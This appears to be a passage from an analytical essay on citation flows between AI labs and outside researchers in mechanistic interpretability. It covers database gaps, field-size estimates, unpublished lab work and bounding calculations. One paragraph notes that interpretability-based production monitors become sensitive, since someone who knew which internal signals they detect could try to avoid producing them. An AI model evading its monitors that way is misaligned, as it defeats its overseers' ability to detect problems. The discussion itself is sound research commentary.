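In the invented field used earlier, labs wrote 100 of 1,000 papers. Suppose a database lacks 50 of those lab papers, along with their reference lists. The table shows what a researcher would find if the missing papers were typical lab papers, and what they would find if the missing papers received three-quarters of the citations to labs.

| | Complete record | 50 typical lab papers missing | 50 highly cited lab papers missing |
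|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' share of papers | 10% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Labs' references that go to labs | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Outside references that go to labs | 30% | 18% | 10% |
| Outside references to labs, compared with expected | 3.0 times | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |

Both reference shares fall whether the papers missing from the records are typical or famous. The comparison with the expected share rises slightly if they are typical and falls sharply if they are famous.

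The last column is probably more accurate for mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* lists 11 milestones, and two of them, the 2021 framework for analysing transformers and the 2022 study of superposition, first appeared as articles on an Anthropic website. A database that leaves out such articles understates how much outside researchers use lab work.

### How big is the field?

Calculating the labs' expected share requires the total number of interpretability papers, but published totals differ widely. *Position* (2026), which argues that explainability research needs better foundations, used a language model to find papers on interpretability or explainability at several conferences. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) searched Semantic Scholar for interpretability papers on language processing. The table compares their totals with four others.

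| Source | What it counts | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| *Unboxing the Black Box* | Web of Science records for "mechanistic interpretability" in 2024 | 23 |
| Khanbayov and Kurban | Mechanistic interpretability papers at three conferences in 2025 | 100 |
| *Position* | Interpretability and explainability papers at ACL in 2025 | 108 |
| The project on three machine-learning conferences | Safety papers on interpretability, 2019–2026 | 657 |
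| *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* | Interpretability papers on language processing, 2015–2024 | 2,009 |
| *Mechanist* | Studies of the mechanisms inside AI models | 13,000 |

The lowest figure covers one phrase in one year, in a database that doesn't list blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, who compiled the figure for *Unboxing the Black Box*, add that many people who do this kind of research don't know or use the phrase.

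The project that found 657 papers did not depend on a phrase, but it covered only three conferences. It also put research on explainable AI in a separate category, and its compilers call the boundary fuzzy.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* began with 14,676 search results and used a language model to discard about six in seven. One of the researchers hand-checked a sample of the papers the model kept and found that 96% were relevant. The check doesn't show how many relevant papers the model discarded.

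The collection of 13,000 studies in *Mechanist* is deliberately broad because the AI system that uses it works on topics as varied as how models store knowledge and how scientific models represent biology. Many of the studies would probably not count as interpretability in a narrower survey.

The choice of total can decide the result. Suppose the same 60 lab papers appear in both the 657 and the 13,000. Labs' expected share of references is then 9% with the smaller total and under 0.5% with the larger. A paper with 30% of its references to labs would cite them about 3 times as often as expected by the first measure and 65 times as often by the second. The smaller total is better for this purpose, since few people writing about sparse autoencoders would consider citing most of the 13,000.

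### A survey that missed Google DeepMind's work

A search can also miss a large part of a single lab's output. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a survey for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of the 80 papers they found, 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest topic after improving human feedback.

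They read through the companies' websites and used a program to search arXiv for papers with certain terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies.

A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied online that the survey had missed several of the company's papers. They listed three, plus two that would qualify under a broader definition of mechanistic interpretability. One of the three mattered to researchers at Anthropic because it introduced JumpReLU sparse autoencoders.

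The survey team answered that most of the papers had no search term in the title and no link from the company's website. They agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add the papers because they had not done a similar special search for the other companies.

They later corrected a separate code error that had wrongly excluded some papers. If all five papers were still missing from the corrected version, the survey found at most 19 of 24, or 79%. That would be respectable for a title search, since *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics test language models, estimates that its own title search caught about 60% of the relevant papers in two topics. The papers it missed tested models that were further behind the best available than those in the papers it found, so a title search can give a skewed sample as well as a small one.

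The exchange also raised the question of what counts as a paper. Delaney and colleagues had included Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of short research notes, because Anthropic's website listed it among its papers. The Google DeepMind researcher pointed to two of the team's forum posts that were of a similar standard but that the survey had left out. Delaney and colleagues preferred to accept each company's own definition of a paper. That approach is consistent, but it means that how a lab labels work on its website can change how much interpretability research it appears to do.

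The error may have spread to other studies. Strauss and colleagues added the survey's lists for Anthropic and OpenAI to their own data, but left out its list for Google DeepMind.

### Influence through notes and forum posts

*Circuits Updates* shows how a lab can influence outside researchers through work that no database lists. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes like informal remarks at a lab meeting. The April 2024 issue described a way to train sparse autoencoders without forcing the vector that represents each feature to have a length of one, as earlier versions had. The training penalty was changed to allow for the varying lengths.

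The open-source library dictionary_learning then included the method. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller, both outside the labs at the time, had started the library to help people train sparse autoencoders. One of its training options is named after the April update. A student who chooses that option is using Anthropic's method, but may cite only the library or the better-known 2023 Anthropic paper.

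Some ideas in formal research also began as forum posts. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, a method that shows which word a model would predict if its processing stopped at an earlier layer. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, researchers quickly adopted it and applied it to many kinds of model. It also led to other "lenses", including Anthropic's recent Jacobian lens. A pseudonymous post has no affiliation, so even a database that included it wouldn't show whether the logit lens came from a lab or from outside.

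This work is easier to recover than its absence from databases suggests. A 2026 paper on Transformer Circuits, the website where Anthropic publishes *Circuits Updates* and many of its longer interpretability papers, has its references in BibTeX, a format that software can read. A short program could collect lists like that one. Forum posts are harder to collect from because they often link to a source in passing where a paper would have a reference.

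The survey by Barez and colleagues could help identify the most important unindexed works. Its chart of interpretability methods colours formally published examples differently from work without peer review. Checking the second group against OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar would show how much of the work specialists consider important is missing from those indexes.

### What labs do not publish

Unpublished work is a harder problem. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report in which Heikkilä and Morris discussed the possibility that the company was publishing less for competitive reasons. Strauss and colleagues add that Google DeepMind had changed from a pure research lab into one that also builds a product, Gemini.

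Their data is weak evidence of secrecy because Microsoft's output also fell noticeably, as did that of Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial model like Gemini to protect. This wider decline suggests that part of the cause lies in the data, such as a delay before recent papers reach the database. A change in publication policy is a plausible explanation for the steeper fall at Google DeepMind, but the database may also have had trouble with the company's new name after it merged with Google Brain in April 2023.

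The figures also cover generative AI in general, so the trend in interpretability could have been the opposite. Khanbayov and Kurban found 3.7 times as many papers on mechanistic interpretability across the field in 2025 as in the year before.

Delaney and colleagues suggest several reasons why companies keep safety research private. Some of it also makes models more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Results could have national security implications if foreign governments read them. Researchers may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

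They considered mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, unlike some work on defending models against attack, which could show attackers how to get round the defence. This was reasonable in 2024, when most interpretability research explained how models work and few people relied on it to detect problems.

In the December 2026 update on its priorities, Anthropic's interpretability team says that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Once a monitor uses interpretability, its details become sensitive, as with other defences, because someone who knew which internal signals the monitor detects could try to avoid producing them. Barez and colleagues include malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic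 interpretability. Anthropic has published a great deal about the underlying methods, so it may go on publishing the science while keeping the details of the monitors private.

Outside researchers who work with labs may face the same limits. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access tightly, and that the company must approve publication. If a company blocks a joint paper, the records will show neither the outside author's contribution nor the lab's.

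### Which direction suffers more

Lab secrecy hides more of the labs' use of outside research, such as a monitor built on an academic technique, than of outsiders' use of lab research. Outside researchers can't read unpublished lab work, so they can't draw on it much except through mentors and former employees.

Missing web articles have the opposite effect, because they hide outsiders' citations of labs. The two errors don't cancel out. Adding the articles to the database would give a fairly complete record of what outsiders take from labs, but leave a very incomplete record of what labs take from outsiders. This could make labs look more like the source of the field's ideas than they are.

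### How wrong could the published share be?

In the invented field, 60% of the references in lab papers go to outside work. The two real lab papers whose references were sorted by hand fall on either side of that figure, at 71% for the Anthropic paper and 54% for the OpenAI one. If labs publish only part of their research, the share for all of it is:

Outside share of all work = (fraction published × outside share of published work) + (fraction unpublished × outside share of unpublished work)

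Unpublished work usually has no reference list, so its outside share means the share it would have if someone wrote it up and cited everything it used. For the same reason, the fraction published should be weighted by references, so that a paper with more references counts for more.

Suppose a lab publishes 20% of its work, and 60% of that published work draws on outside researchers. The share of all the lab's work that draws on them could then be anywhere from 12% (0.2 × 60%), if none of the unpublished work does, to 92%, if all of it does. If the lab published 50% of its work, the range would be 30% to 80%.

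Counting more published papers does not narrow the range, because its width always equals the fraction of work that is unpublished.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the unpublished work. The simplest is that the share of its references going to outsiders is within some margin of the share in published work. The last column of the table uses a margin of 20 percentage points, which puts the share in unpublished work between 40% and 80%.

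| Share of lab's work published | Outside share, no assumption | Outside share, unpublished work within 20 points of published |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% to 92% | 44% to 76% |
| 50% | 30% to 80% | 50% to 70% |
| 80% | 48% to 68% | 56% to 64% |

The assumption could be wrong in either direction. Much unpublished work probably builds on the lab's own tools and earlier internal results, which would lower the share that draws on outside research. But labs also try other people's methods and drop them when they don't work. For example, a lab might spend a week testing a university's new kind of sparse autoencoder and publish nothing, which would raise the share. The first effect seems likely to be larger, particularly for work on production monitors, though nobody outside the labs has measured either.

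The *Circuits Updates* notes fall between finished papers and internal memos, so a researcher could compare their references with those in Anthropic's full papers as an indirect test of how much internal work draws on outsiders. If outside work makes up a similar share of the references in both, it becomes more plausible that the same is true of internal work. If the notes cite far fewer outsiders, internal work probably draws on them even less. The notes are short and may omit formal citations, so the researcher would also have to count links and mentions.

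The assumption matters most when comparing the two groups. In the invented field, outside researchers send 30% of their references to labs, and labs send 60% of theirs to outsiders. Outside researchers also leave work unpublished, such as a fellow's abandoned project. If they publish 80% of their work, the share of references that go to labs across all of it, published and unpublished, lies between 24% and 44%. Without further assumptions, we can conclude that labs draw more on outsiders than outsiders draw on labs only if the labs' lowest possible share is above 44%. That requires labs to publish more than 73% of their work, which seems unlikely.

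With the 20-point margin for both groups, the range for outside researchers shrinks to between 26% and 34%. The labs' range starts at 44% even if they publish only a fifth of their work, so their share is still larger. This modest assumption about unpublished work is enough to support the comparison, but it leaves the exact size of the labs' share uncertain.

### Records that could fill the gap

The most useful number would be the fraction of their interpretability projects that labs publish, which alone would give the width of the range. A lab could calculate it by counting how many of last year's projects led to a public paper or article, and could release it without revealing any research.

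A survey of lab staff could find more of this influence. Mosbach and colleagues' survey found influence that citations miss, but few of its respondents worked in industry. A better survey for this purpose would ask about projects instead of general opinions. Staff could list the outside work that changed how they did their last finished project, published or not. People forget where ideas came from, and a lab's managers might not allow the survey, but even a few dozen answers would be more direct evidence about unpublished work than any citation count.

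Labs already publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model before release and sometimes name the interpretability methods the testers used. Strauss and colleagues excluded these cards from their data, which is sensible when counting research papers. But the cards are useful for tracing influence because they show a lab relying on a method to make a decision, as Anthropic did with natural language autoencoders. Someone could list each method in the cards and trace it to its first public description. The cards will omit methods that staff used only in early research, and they may name a technique without identifying who invented it.

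Code is a more exact record of whose work was used than a reference list is. Programs list the libraries they need, and public code repositories record the date of every change. A researcher could find out when an outside library added a lab's method, as dictionary_learning did, or when a lab's published code began to use an outside library. Reference lists can't answer these questions of timing. But most lab code is private, so code has the same bias as citations and shows outsiders using lab work more often than the reverse. It also records routine use of general tools such as PyTorch, which is very weak evidence of influence.

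Hiring histories would show ideas that researchers brought to new employers, such as Hoagy Cunningham's knowledge of sparse autoencoders. Commercial workforce data is a poor source for a field this small. ETO's tracker, which uses data from the workforce firm Revelio Labs, counts about 11 AI workers at Anthropic, though the company's interpretability team alone had 17 people in April 2024. ETO warns that the tracker may omit recent hires. For researchers who publish, affiliations on dated papers are more reliable, and those of the 50 or 100 most prominent researchers could be checked by hand.

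Outside assessors who work inside labs may be the best placed to see unpublished research. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations the following month. The assessors' job is to examine safety, and nobody has asked them to study where ideas come from. They could still report a total, such as how many of the monitoring methods they saw began outside the company. This would reveal little that a competitor could use.

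Two of OpenAI's four assessors, Transluce and Goodfire, also do interpretability research. Their staff may suggest methods that OpenAI adopts without publishing, and may learn more about which problems are worth working on. Confidentiality could prevent them from explaining in a later paper where they learned this.
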